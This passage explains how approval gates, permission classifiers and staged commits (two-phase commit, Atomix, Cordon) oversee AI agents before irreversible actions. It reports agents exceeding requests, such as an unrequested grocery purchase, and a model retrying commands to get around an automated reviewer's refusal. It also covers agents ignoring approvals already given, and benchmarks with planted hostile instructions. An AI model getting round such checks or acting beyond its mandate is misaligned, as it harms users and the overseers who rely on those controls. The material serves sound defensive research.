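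Waghmare and Sufi suggest a policy for each reversibility class. The agent asks before an R2 (compensable) action unless it has a budget approved in advance, asks before each R3 action, and never takes an R4 action on its own authority.

Relying on the agent alone at a commit point is risky because it can lose an instruction when its context shrinks, as the OpenClaw assistant did. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that the system's settings should list the actions that need approval, and that the software running the tools should enforce the list. That software checks every call, whatever is in the agent's context.

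For the invoice agent, a fixed rule on the payment tool is enough, since no other tool moves money. A coding agent's command line can do almost anything, so its gate has to judge each command, and a classifier will misjudge some. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a classifier that sorted tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting. In simulations that banned one category at a time, it missed 14 per cent of the tools that belonged in the banned category and wrongly blocked 4 per cent of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person cut the misses only to 11 per cent, because the classifier was confident about most of its mistakes.

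### Who answers, and what silence means

The reviewer has to be able to recognise the error. A manager who orders a payment may know that the company owes the money but not which bank account is the supplier's. An accounts clerk might know both. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who leaves approvals for coding work to the classifier but goes back to reviewing the agent's output personally when it affects other teams.

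A classifier can approve or block an action at any hour, but Anthropic's would probably approve the invoice agent's payment to the wrong firm, because the user asked for a payment and the call is well-formed. The classifier doesn't see the tools' outputs, so it can't compare the bank account with the name on the invoice.

When nobody answers, the safe default is to do nothing. If Anthropic's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person. If it has no screen on which to ask, it ends the process. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a "watch mode" that pauses the agent on sensitive websites, such as a bank's, when the user becomes inactive.

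The invoice agent should save the prepared payment and wait, because ending the process would waste its 49 steps of checking. If the clerk approves the next morning, the software has to check again that the invoice is unpaid, in case someone paid it overnight. Waiting can also do harm, for example when a server is failing and the agent needs permission to restart it. The builder should name a second reviewer for such cases beforehand.

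### When a question is worth its cost

A question takes up the reviewer's time and interrupts other work. It prevents a loss only if the agent is wrong and the reviewer notices. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent is wrong, $c$ the chance that the reviewer catches the error, $L$ the loss if the action goes ahead, and $k$ the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

$$p\,c\,L > k$$

Suppose the invoice agent has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong about a payment of 5,000 dollars, the reviewer catches 60 per cent of such errors, and a question costs 3 dollars. Asking then avoids an average loss of 0.02 × 0.60 × 5,000 = 60 dollars. If the reviewer falls into the habit of approving and catches only 2 per cent of errors, asking avoids an average loss of 2 dollars, which is less than the question costs. Asking saves money on average only if the reviewer catches more than 3 per cent of errors.

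Even then, the agent shouldn't pay without review, because the company would still lose an average of 100 dollars on each unreviewed payment. The company needs a better check, such as software that compares the bank account with an independent supplier record.

Reviewers also refuse some valid actions. If $f$ is the chance of such a refusal and $D$ is what it costs, the rule becomes

$$p\,c\,L > k + (1-p)\,f\,D$$

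If the clerk wrongly refuses one valid payment in ten and each refusal costs 20 dollars in delay and phone calls, the cost of asking rises from 3 dollars to just under 5. The loss $L$ can also be smaller than the payment. If the recipient usually returns the money, $L$ is mostly the cost of getting it back.

### Replaying recorded runs through a gate

Waghmare and Sufi estimated how many questions different gates would trigger by replaying 2,158 recorded benchmark runs by one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The task was harmless in 1,209 runs, and in the other 949 the benchmark had planted hostile instructions in the agent's material. The harmful goal was achieved in 47 runs, and in 29 of these the researchers could attribute that outcome to a particular action.

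| Gate | Harmful actions stopped, of 29 | Questions in the harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Asks only at high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Asks at every write | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session-aware | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session-aware, with web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The session-aware gate tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the gate stops each later call that could send data outside, unless the destination is on an approved list. It stopped 11 more harmful actions than the rule of asking at every write, with only nine more questions.

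All 11 depend on how the gate treats web reading. A request for a web page can carry data in its address, so the session-aware gate counts it as a possible disclosure. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading instead, the session-aware gate's advantage disappeared. The replay therefore supports watching the web requests of an agent that has read private data, but it isn't evidence that tracking a session helps in other ways.

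No person answered these questions, and the replay continued after each one. If reviewers caught 60 per cent of the 29 harmful actions, the gate would prevent about 17 of them. Such gates also often interrupted ordinary work in the replay. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had originally succeeded would have passed the session-aware gate without a question.

### How people answer

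Users of coding agents approve nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97 per cent, and the company's earlier post on auto mode put it at 93. Most prompts concern safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude submitted for approval, but they may have done so because they preferred another plan, not because they saw a danger.

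In a better test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers caught about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Habit probably explains the drop, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have approved them more quickly from the start. The testers had no code of their own at stake, and Anthropic has an interest in promoting its classifier.

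At these catch rates, a question about the 5,000-dollar payment avoids 17 dollars of loss early in a session but only 5 dollars after 50 prompts. That is still slightly more than the 3 dollars it costs to ask. The 50 earlier questions cost 150 dollars in total and reduced the value of this one by 12 dollars. The rule for a single question leaves out this reduction, so a builder has to consider how each question affects the answers to later ones.

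The classifier did somewhat worse on dangerous actions from real work. In Anthropic's earlier post, it missed 17 per cent of 52 such actions that Claude had attempted in employees' sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary calls. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

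Security researchers knew about this kind of habit long before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites 2010 work by Böhme and Köpsell, who found that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown during installation. Akhawe and Felt reported in 2013 that a security warning's effect depends strongly on its design.

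Practitioners describe similar habits today. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 21 per cent said they approved by default, and 34 per cent said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own care, so the true figures are probably worse. But 77 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which suggests that attention lasts longer when a request has obvious consequences.

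Some users switch the prompts off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Of the 290 reports of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved actions that users had allowed the agent to take without asking. In 31 reports, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

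Reducing the number of prompts isn't enough. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group decided on every action. Another first set a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The rules cut the prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but the group with rules blocked only 40 per cent of the excessive actions, while the group without rules blocked 60 per cent.

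People in the group with rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions that came up. For instance, 61 per cent approved a 25-dollar airport lounge pass that nobody had requested, compared with 32 per cent of the group that decided on everything. The figures for permanently deleting an old timesheet were 59 and 35 per cent. Yan did not assign all the participants at random, and no real money was at stake. The result still shows that an "ask" rule only postpones the decision and people may decide worse when the question arrives.

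### What a good request contains

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better request improves the answers. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from an agent. Half of the requests broke the user's original instructions. In one, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send the auditor a file it had built from the raw invoice rows several steps earlier. The recipient and file name both looked fine, so a reviewer who saw only those could not have spotted the problem.

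| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action and its details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, plus the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

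Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the combined effect may have reduced unsafe approvals further, by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Half of the requests were bad, so the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than a clerk who sees one bad payment in 50.

Even so, the extra reading seems worthwhile for a large payment. In the 5,000-dollar example, the reviewer spends 17 more seconds per payment and the catch rate rises from 45 to 76 per cent, which prevents about 31 dollars more loss per payment.

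Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), guidance from Amazon Web Services for designers, recommends showing the unique identifier of everything an action affects and stating whether the change is permanent. The button should name the action, such as "Delete". For the invoice agent that confused two suppliers, a good request might read:

> This request covers one payment of $5,000.00 to Harlow Supplies Ltd, account ending 4417, for invoice 2208. The invoice came from Harlow Supply Co., but the account number comes from the file for Harlow Supplies Ltd. The agent opened 9 of the 12 delivery notes. After you send the payment, only the recipient can return the money.

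The buttons would be "Pay $5,000" and "Don't pay". A clerk who reads the request can see the mistake from step 2. Software should fill in the details from the invoice, the supplier file and the log of tool calls. If the agent wrote the request, it would probably leave out the difference between the names, because it has already treated the two firms as one.

### One approval for one action

The clerk's approval should cover only this payment. The gate stores the recipient, account, amount and invoice number that the clerk saw, and compares them with the payment call just before the call runs. If any of them has changed, the clerk has to decide again. The approval also expires after one use, so a restarted agent cannot use it to pay twice.

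A common mistake is to treat approval for one action as approval for others. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but counted an earlier, vaguer statement as permission. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), but that request did not authorise a forced update that could overwrite the project's history.

Standing permissions can be too broad. Anthropic found that 43 per cent of active command-line users had allowed all scripts in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing every command. Permission to spend up to 200 dollars a day on refundable bookings is much narrower. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference, so software should not turn them into a standing rule.

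A refusal also needs a clear scope. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise an agent may respond to a refused deletion by trying a different delete command. In tests by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around an automated reviewer's refusal in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around one.

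### How reliably agents ask

Developers also train agents to ask without an external gate. OpenAI listed confirmation prompts before critical actions among the safeguards for Operator, the web-browsing agent it released in January 2025. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* reproduces the agent's instructions, which required it to ask before the final step of any task with external side effects, but not before intermediate steps such as adding goods to a cart. This rule suits purchases better than tasks in which the agent deletes something before the final step.

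According to figures from Operator's system card, relayed by the blog thezvi, the agent made errors on 13 per cent of standard tasks and serious errors, such as emailing the wrong person, on 5 per cent. Confirmations reduced these rates by 90 per cent, but they did not always work. In February 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Operator* page, the agent made a $31.43 grocery purchase for a user who had asked only for a price comparison.

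In July 2025, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT agent asked the user first for 91.0 per cent of the actions that required it. Two versions of Operator, which ChatGPT agent built on, had scored 90.8 and 92.1 per cent. OpenAI considered 91.0 an underestimate because the test counted some correct behaviour as failure. The agent did better on critical actions, asking first for 100.0 per cent of financial transactions and 99.9 per cent of high-stakes messages. These figures don't show how often it asked needlessly.

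OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra reports tests that measured harmful outcomes in simulated office applications, with and without a written policy on when the model should ask. The policy is on by default for users.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
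| Unauthorised external messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All misaligned outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The written policy made a large difference to Sol and a small one to Astra, which was already much more careful. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, so 4.3 per cent is not the rate for everyday purchases. It is still high enough that a company should build the gate on payments into its own software, even if the agent usually asks.

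### Stopping for a stated reason

An agent can also ask for approval it already has, or a question that the reviewer can't answer. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose *informed abstention*, in which the agent holds off on its next action, names what is missing and turns to a specific way of getting it. They see this as part of doing the task well, because the agent declines only the next step, not the whole task.

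The right response depends on what is missing. If the user hasn't said which invoice to pay, the agent asks. If the agent can't confirm that the bank details are current, it makes one limited check and hands the case to a person if the check fails. If the user hasn't approved a binding action, the agent prepares it, states the consequences and asks for approval. If a builder uses the same yes-or-no prompt for all three cases, the user may approve a payment whose bank details nobody has verified.

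Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models in 144 simulated scenarios from personnel work and server administration. In 120 scenarios something necessary was missing, and in the other 24 the user had supplied everything, including explicit approval. A written instruction to pause made all the models safer, but some then ignored approval the user had already given. GPT-4o carried out 19 of the 24 approved tasks without the instruction and only one with it.

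When software outside the agent made the checks, GPT-4o carried out 22 of the 24 approved tasks. Across the seven models, this software blocked 87.5 to 90.8 per cent of the hazardous scenarios and allowed 75 to 91.7 per cent of the approved tasks. In some of the hazardous scenarios it did not block, the agent had declined without calling a tool, so there was nothing to block.

This is good evidence that a written instruction alone can have unpredictable effects, but the exact rates are uncertain because each approved task accounts for about four percentage points. The experiment also did not test the recommended guard, a separate model that reads only the user's latest message. The guard in the experiment read the whole conversation.

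### The case against asking

If an agent has to check with its user before every important step, the user can't leave it to work alone. Futurism made this objection to Operator. A participant in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) said they would rather do a task themselves than check every step. A practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that clicking something every 10 seconds defeats the point of being faster.

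Newer models still have this problem. OpenAI tells developers that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask when an answer could change the result, and may stop when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. Anthropic reports that business customers who use its classifier instead of prompts submit about 25 per cent more code changes, though this may be because more productive developers are more likely to adopt it.

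The objection is strong when a gate stops ordinary commands, but much weaker when it stops only a few large payments. If 2 per cent of payments are wrong and each question costs 3 dollars, asking is worthwhile for payments above 250 dollars when the reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors. If the reviewer catches only 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold rises to about 1,100 dollars. The threshold should apply to the running total for each recipient, because 20 payments of 240 dollars to the wrong firm add up to 4,800 dollars.

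Asking before the end of a task can save time. Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise agents, either with checks along the way or with one check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the average completion time by 13.5 per cent, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The model that placed these checks assumes that the agent can redo bad work, so we can't use it to decide whether an agent should ask before a payment. But it does suggest that in the invoice run, the agent could usefully ask the clerk to confirm the supplier right after step 2. The answer takes a few seconds and can prevent 48 steps of work on the wrong file.

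## Holding effects back until they can be committed together

Many tasks end with several actions that belong together, but a clerk who approves the invoice agent's payment decides about only one of them. The agent may also have to mark the invoice as paid in the company's accounts and email the supplier a notice. If it sends the email and the bank then refuses the payment, the supplier will expect money that isn't coming.

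A *staged effect* is one that the agent has prepared and recorded but not yet released. If the agent stages all three effects, software or a person can check them together and release either all of them or none. Database engineers' best-known solution to this problem, developed decades ago, is two-phase commit, which requires every system involved to guarantee that it can complete its part before any of them does. Most of an agent's tools can't provide that guarantee.

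### Two-phase commit

In database work, a *transaction* is a group of changes that must either all happen or all not happen. When the changes are on several computers, one of them may fail after another has already made its change. *Two-phase commit* prevents this by having every participant promise that it can carry out its part before any of them does so. Gray (1978), in *Notes on data base operating systems*, wrote the classic account. The protocol has four steps:

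1. A program called the coordinator asks each participant to prepare.
2. Each participant checks that it can do its part. If it can, it saves what it needs to finish or undo the work, and votes yes. Otherwise it votes no.
3. If all the votes are yes, the coordinator writes "commit" in its log. If any vote is no or missing, it aborts the transaction.
4. The coordinator sends the decision to the participants, and they carry it out.

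Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, compares committing effects together to a wedding, in which the minister asks both partners for their consent before pronouncing them married. A participant in the commit can withdraw on its own until it votes yes, but not afterward.

The protocol adds modest overhead. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, count $3N-1$ messages for $N$ participants when nothing fails, or eight for three participants. To cope with crashes, each computer also keeps a log that survives a restart and sets a time limit on some of its waiting.

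| Time of the crash | If a participant crashes | If the coordinator crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the participant votes | The coordinator receives no vote in time and aborts | The participant receives no request in time and can abort on its own |
| After a yes vote, before the decision | The others can still commit; after restarting, the participant finds its promise in its log and asks for the decision | Participants that voted yes may have to wait until the coordinator restarts |
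| After the coordinator logs the decision | The participant restarts, asks for the decision if it doesn't have it, and carries it out | The coordinator restarts, finds the decision in its log and sends it again |

The participants can get stuck if the coordinator crashes after they have all voted yes. They can't safely commit or abort on their own, because the coordinator may have decided either way and told one of them before it crashed. Asking each other helps only if one of them has received the decision. Otherwise, they have to keep the money or records reserved until the coordinator restarts. Gray and Lamport reduce this danger with a protocol that uses several coordinators and keeps working as long as a majority of them do, so one of three can fail.

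### Why an agent can't simply adopt it

Two-phase commit works only if every participant supports a prepare step. An ordinary email server has no way to guarantee that it will deliver a message later, and most shops either accept an order or don't. The agent's own software can't add the missing guarantee from outside.

Companies also have good reasons not to offer a prepare step, in which they vote on whether they can commit. A hotel that voted yes would have to hold a room until a coordinator run by a stranger told it to book or release the room. Helland and Haderle point out in *Engagements* that business operations can involve independent systems and last for days or weeks, which makes the usual database guarantees hard to provide.

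In 1981, Gray used a travel agency to show the same problem. Each booking is a complete transaction with an airline or hotel, so if the customer cancels the trip, the agency can't abort the bookings and has to make new transactions that cancel them.

However, one part of the database approach doesn't require the tool's cooperation. Gray distinguishes actions that a system can undo, such as changing a database, from "real" actions, such as dispensing cash, which the system must delay until the transaction commits. An agent's software can follow this rule with any tool by delaying the call.

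Even if every participant supported a prepare step, a yes vote would mean only that the participant can do what the agent asked. If the invoice agent confused two suppliers at step 2, the bank would still vote yes, because the company has enough money and the recipient's account exists. The company would then pay the wrong firm, even though the protocol had worked correctly.

### Everyday substitutes

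Many ordinary services let an agent prepare an effect before making it final, but few guarantee as much as a participant in two-phase commit does.

| Substitute | What the agent prepares | What makes it final | What the other side promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | An unsent email or payment order | Sending it | Nothing |
| Card authorisation | A reserved amount on a customer's card | Capture, the request that collects the money | Usually to pay, until the authorisation expires |
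| Refundable hold | A seat or room in the traveller's name | Payment, or the end of free cancellation | To keep the seat or room until a set time |
| Infrastructure plan | A list of servers and databases to create, change or delete | Applying the plan | Nothing |
| Gradual deployment | A new version of a program for a few users | Extending it to everyone | Nothing |

Card authorisations and holds come closest to a prepare step. Programmers call the general pattern a tentative operation or "try-confirm-cancel", according to the reference website Enterprise Integration Patterns. The provider waits for confirmation and cancels the operation if told to or, usually, if time runs out. The time limit keeps the provider from waiting forever for a crashed coordinator, but the hold may expire before the agent confirms it. If a hotel holds a room until 17:00, an airline holds a seat until 18:00 and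 the clerk approves the trip at 17:30, the agent can get the flight but may have lost the room. The clerk therefore has to decide before the earliest hold expires.

Drafts and infrastructure plans let someone see what an agent is about to do. A plan for the PocketOS agent's change would have listed a storage volume to delete, although the agent's task gave it no reason to delete anything. But applying a plan can still fail halfway through, and a mail server can reject a draft that looked fine.

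Gradual deployment limits the size of an effect but doesn't hold it back. If a faulty new version charges every customer twice, releasing it to 1 per cent of 20,000 customers reduces the number of double charges from 20,000 to 200, but those 200 customers still need refunds.

### Atomix and the trip

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) applies Gray's rule about real actions to the tools agents already use. In its example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then sends the traveller a confirmation email. The flight hold is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and nobody can unsend the email.

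The builder gives each tool an *adapter*, a short piece of code that specifies which resources a call touches and what kind of effect it has. The trip then goes through four stages.

During execution, the agent calls its tools. Atomix makes the reservations immediately, because they can be canceled, and the agent receives the real confirmations. Atomix holds back the email and tells the agent only that the email is queued.

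Once every call has returned, the software that runs the agent seals the list of everything the trip has read or changed. If the agent tries to add something later, Atomix aborts the trip. The list has to be closed because a check of the whole group would not cover anything added afterwards.

**Progress check.** Other agents may be working on the same bookings, so Atomix numbers each transaction in order. Every resource $r$ has a *frontier*, which the software raises to a given number only when all transactions with lower numbers have finished with that resource. A transaction $T$ with number $e(T)$ may commit only when

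$$\mathrm{frontier}(r) \ge e(T) \quad \text{for every resource } r \text{ that } T \text{ has read or may change}$$

If the trip is number 8 and number 7 is still changing the same flight booking, the trip waits. If number 7 then commits a change to something the trip has already read, the trip's plan is out of date, so Atomix aborts the trip and schedules another attempt.

If the trip commits, Atomix sends the email and treats the reservations as final. If it aborts, for instance because the flight booking failed, Atomix discards the email and cancels the other reservations in reverse order, though the hotel may still keep its fee.

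Atomix therefore still makes the hotel reservation before the check, and that reservation is a commit point. The builder could have Atomix hold the reservation back as well, but then the agent wouldn't know whether the hotel had a room. Booking a rate with free cancellation avoids both problems.

### How well Atomix worked

Mohammadi and colleagues first tested recovery from technical faults. GPT-4.1 worked on 30 customer-service tasks in a simulated shop, and each tool call had a 30 per cent chance of a fault, such as a lost response after the tool had made the change. With Atomix, the agent completed 17 of the 30 tasks without leaving duplicates or other leftover changes. Restoring a saved state and replaying the work did almost as well, with 16. With each of six other approaches, including no protection, the agent completed between zero and two.

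Atomix's advantage depends heavily on how faults occur. When each call had an independent 10 per cent chance of a fault, Atomix completed 22 tasks and an unprotected agent completed eight. When faults came in bursts at a similar overall rate, Atomix completed 20 and the unprotected agent 18. The researchers chose these rates to stress the systems, not to match real services, so the test doesn't show how much a company would gain.

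The evidence on irreversible actions is stronger. In 500 trials, a problem such as a tool failure or an outdated reading arose before the end, so the agent's email should not have been sent. Atomix sent none of these emails, so its true error rate in such cases is probably below 0.74 per cent. An unprotected agent sent all 500, a method that replays from a saved state sent 200, and one that acts at once and compensates later sent 400. Atomix also delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of valid cases. Two older techniques did equally well but needed more code for each tool.

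These results depend on the builder labeling each tool correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email tool, Atomix let through 300 of the 500 invalid emails. The doubtful labels in the MCP registry would therefore be a poor basis for this safeguard.

Atomix added 7.7 microseconds to each step, which is negligible next to a typical tool call of 50 milliseconds to 10 seconds. But the prototype runs in a single process, so a company with agents on many machines would have to extend it.

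Atomix also can't make two irreversible effects happen together. If a trip needs two non-refundable tickets, it buys one and then the other, and the second purchase may fail. Only the sellers could prevent this, by offering a prepare step. A builder can reduce the risk by having the agent start with the purchase that is more likely to fail, so that if it does, the other ticket hasn't been bought yet.

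### Cordon and the origin of data

Atomix checks whether the work around an email has finished, but not whether the email should go to its recipient. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent diagnosing a system outage. The agent reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a message for a company chat channel. Each step is normal, but together they could send the secret to everyone in the channel.

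Cordon makes changes to local files in a private copy and puts messages and other external actions in an *outbox*. It also records which results the agent used to produce later ones. For the outage, the record would link the log to the summary and the summary to the chat message. Before releasing anything, Cordon checks the whole task $T$ against this condition:

$$\mathrm{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \mathrm{valid}(T, C_t) \land \mathrm{staged}(E) \land \mathrm{recoverable}(W, D)$$

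$C_t$ stands for what the user wants, what the agent has authority to do and what company policy allows at time $t$. The task can commit only if it satisfies all three, its external effects $E$ are still in the outbox, and Cordon can restore every file the agent has written ($W$) or deleted ($D$). Any approval from a person covers one action, one destination and a limited time.

If an agent summarises a log that contains a secret key, Cordon treats the summary as derived from a secret even if the key no longer appears in it. This catches a key that the agent has encoded or paraphrased, but it could also hold back a harmless count of the errors in the same log unless someone has authorised the channel.

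Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each led to a forbidden effect. An unprotected agent committed the forbidden effect in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as output filters and checks on individual tools, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45. In one case, a routine-looking helper command secretly added data to a file that controls remote access to the computer. Cordon detected the change in its private copy and blocked it.

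The researchers built the workflows from five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, which makes its perfect score less impressive. Every workflow was also risky, so the test couldn't measure how often Cordon blocks legitimate work. On samples from two ordinary benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it (90.0 against 87.5 per cent on one, and 100 per cent in both cases on the other), which suggests that it rarely prevents them from finishing.

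Cordon also undid local changes well. In 15 trials of five failed tasks, it restored the files in a median of about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume every time. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, and none of the resumed tasks passed. When someone approved every request, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. That is a small delay for a task that needs a check anyway, though a busy person would take much longer to answer.

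### Agentic Transaction and the quality of the work

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) uses the same idea earlier in a run. It adapts the four ACID database guarantees: atomicity (all or nothing), consistency (the result obeys the rules), isolation (simultaneous transactions don't disturb each other) and durability (committed results survive a crash). The agent analyses data in cycles of exploring the files, writing and running code, and checking the result. If the check fails, the system discards that attempt, including its text in the agent's context, and retries up to twice.

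The check looks for errors when the code runs and asks a language model to review the work. It also tests whether the agent based its code on what it found. A small second model calculates how likely each part of the code is, given a context $c$:

$$\mathrm{conf}(y \mid c) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, c)\right)$$

Here $y$ is a piece of code with $n$ tokens. The system calculates this once with the agent's findings in the context and once without them. If the two values are close, the agent could have written the same code without looking at the data, and the system prompts it to try again.

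On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, this agent scored 74.6 per cent and Claude Code, using the same underlying model, scored 64.0 per cent. With a stronger model, the gap shrank to 3.2 points (77.4 against 74.2), and the average cost per task rose from 12 to 61 cents.

Discarding failed attempts seems to help. On the environmental tasks, the score fell from 90.0 to 78.3 per cent when the system left failed attempts in the context and the workspace. This fits Rahman and colleagues' finding that one wrong step is often followed by another. However, the agent also had its largest lead over Claude Code with this model on these tasks, so discarding failures may help less elsewhere.

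None of these tasks involved a payment or a message, and the agent could repeat its analysis as often as its budget allowed. The results therefore support checking work before later steps use it, but they don't show that the check is good enough to rely on before an irreversible action.

### What each system checks

| System | What must hold before a commit | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two-phase commit | Every participant has promised that it can do its part | A feasible plan that is wrong |
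| Atomix | The list of effects is closed, earlier conflicting work has finished, and the data read through Atomix is still current | A wrong plan, unless the builder adds a check for it |
| Cordon | The origin of the data, the agent's authority and company policy permit the staged effects as a group | An error that no rule describes |
| Agentic Transaction | The code ran, the agent's findings support it, and a model's review found no serious problem | A wrong finding that the agent treats as evidence |

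For the invoice agent, Atomix's check would keep two agents from paying the same invoice, and Cordon's would keep bank details out of the wrong email. A check like Sun and colleagues' could catch a comparison the agent made without using the delivery notes.

### Hard cases

An agent sometimes needs the result of a held-back action before it can continue. Suppose a traveller's visa form asks for a ticket number, and the ticket is non-refundable. Atomix would return only a notice that the purchase is queued, so the agent couldn't complete the form. The builder has to split the trip into two transactions, one that buys the ticket and one that does the rest, and the traveller may end up with a ticket and no visa. To limit this risk, the agent should wait to buy the ticket until it has placed its refundable holds and made every check that doesn't need the ticket number. It also has to wait for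 settlement before it reports to the traveller. Otherwise it may announce a purchase that Atomix later discards, which would be a false success.

Atomix detects outdated information by counting changes made through Atomix. If an airline raises a fare from 900 to 980 euros while the purchase waits for approval, the count stays the same and the purchase can go ahead. Cordon's protection may not cover services that change on their own either. The builder can have software check the price again just before release and return the purchase to the clerk if the price has risen. The price could still change between that check and the purchase, so the agent needs either a hold that fixes the price or a seller that accepts an order with a maximum price.

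Mohammadi and colleagues had four agents work on the same shop orders, with some trying to cancel an order while others changed its address. Without protection, the agents made about five conflicting changes per run. Locking the order only during each call hardly helped, because one agent could change it while another was still planning. Atomix allowed no conflicts in 100 runs.

This works only if the adapters name every resource that an action affects. Suppose two invoice agents each see 10,000 dollars left in a budget and each stage a payment of 7,000 dollars. If the adapter names only the invoices, both payments go through and the company overspends by 4,000 dollars. If it also names the budget, Atomix makes the later agent start again with the new balance. In a test with deliberately narrow adapters, Atomix allowed 66 violations in 200 trials. Atomix also can't detect when a person spends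 from the same budget through another system.

Atomix can commit a wrong plan if the plan passes every formal check. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave it 22 invalid plans, it committed all of them. It committed none after they added a check of the plans' content, but such a check catches only the errors that someone has written a rule for.

The invoice agent that confused Harlow Supply Co. with Harlow Supplies Ltd could pass all the systems' standard checks. The bank can make the payment, no other agent is working on the invoice, and the agent has authority to pay. Cordon's record would show that the account number came from Harlow Supplies' file, but none of its nine general rules compares supplier names. The check of the agent's findings might even support the payment, because everything the agent read in that file points to the wrong account. The company still needs the separate comparison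 with an independent supplier record.

### What staging does to the risk

Staging gives an agent more time to notice an early mistake. If the invoice agent deletes a delivery note at step 20, Cordon removes it only from the private copy. The original exists until the commit, and the agent may discover in the next 30 steps that it needs the note.

Staging also reduces half-finished outcomes. Suppose the payment, the accounts entry and the email each have an independent 2 per cent chance of failing, and the agent carries them out in order until one fails. The chance that the payment succeeds and a later action fails is

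$$0.98 \times (1 - 0.98^2) \approx 0.039$$

In 10,000 runs, about 390 would end half-finished. None would if all three systems could guarantee success beforehand and those guarantees held. But if the agent also chose the wrong supplier in 200 of the runs, preventing those payments would depend on the check before the commit, because staging alone would stop none of them.

This check also has to be better than each separate check it replaces. Suppose a clerk used to approve the three actions one at a time and had a 30 per cent chance of noticing a wrong plan each time. If those chances were independent, about 34 per cent of wrong plans would pass all three approvals. To do as well with one approval for the whole group, the clerk would have to notice about 66 per cent of wrong plans. A clerk who still noticed only 30 per cent would let through about twice as many as before.

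One review may well be more effective than separate approvals. The clerk can see the actions' combined effect, which helped the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, and can catch an error before it does any harm. With separate approvals, the clerk in this example would discover more than a third of the wrong plans only after the agent had carried out one or two of the actions. A person who misses a mistake once is likely to miss it again, so three approvals catch fewer mistakes than the calculation suggests.

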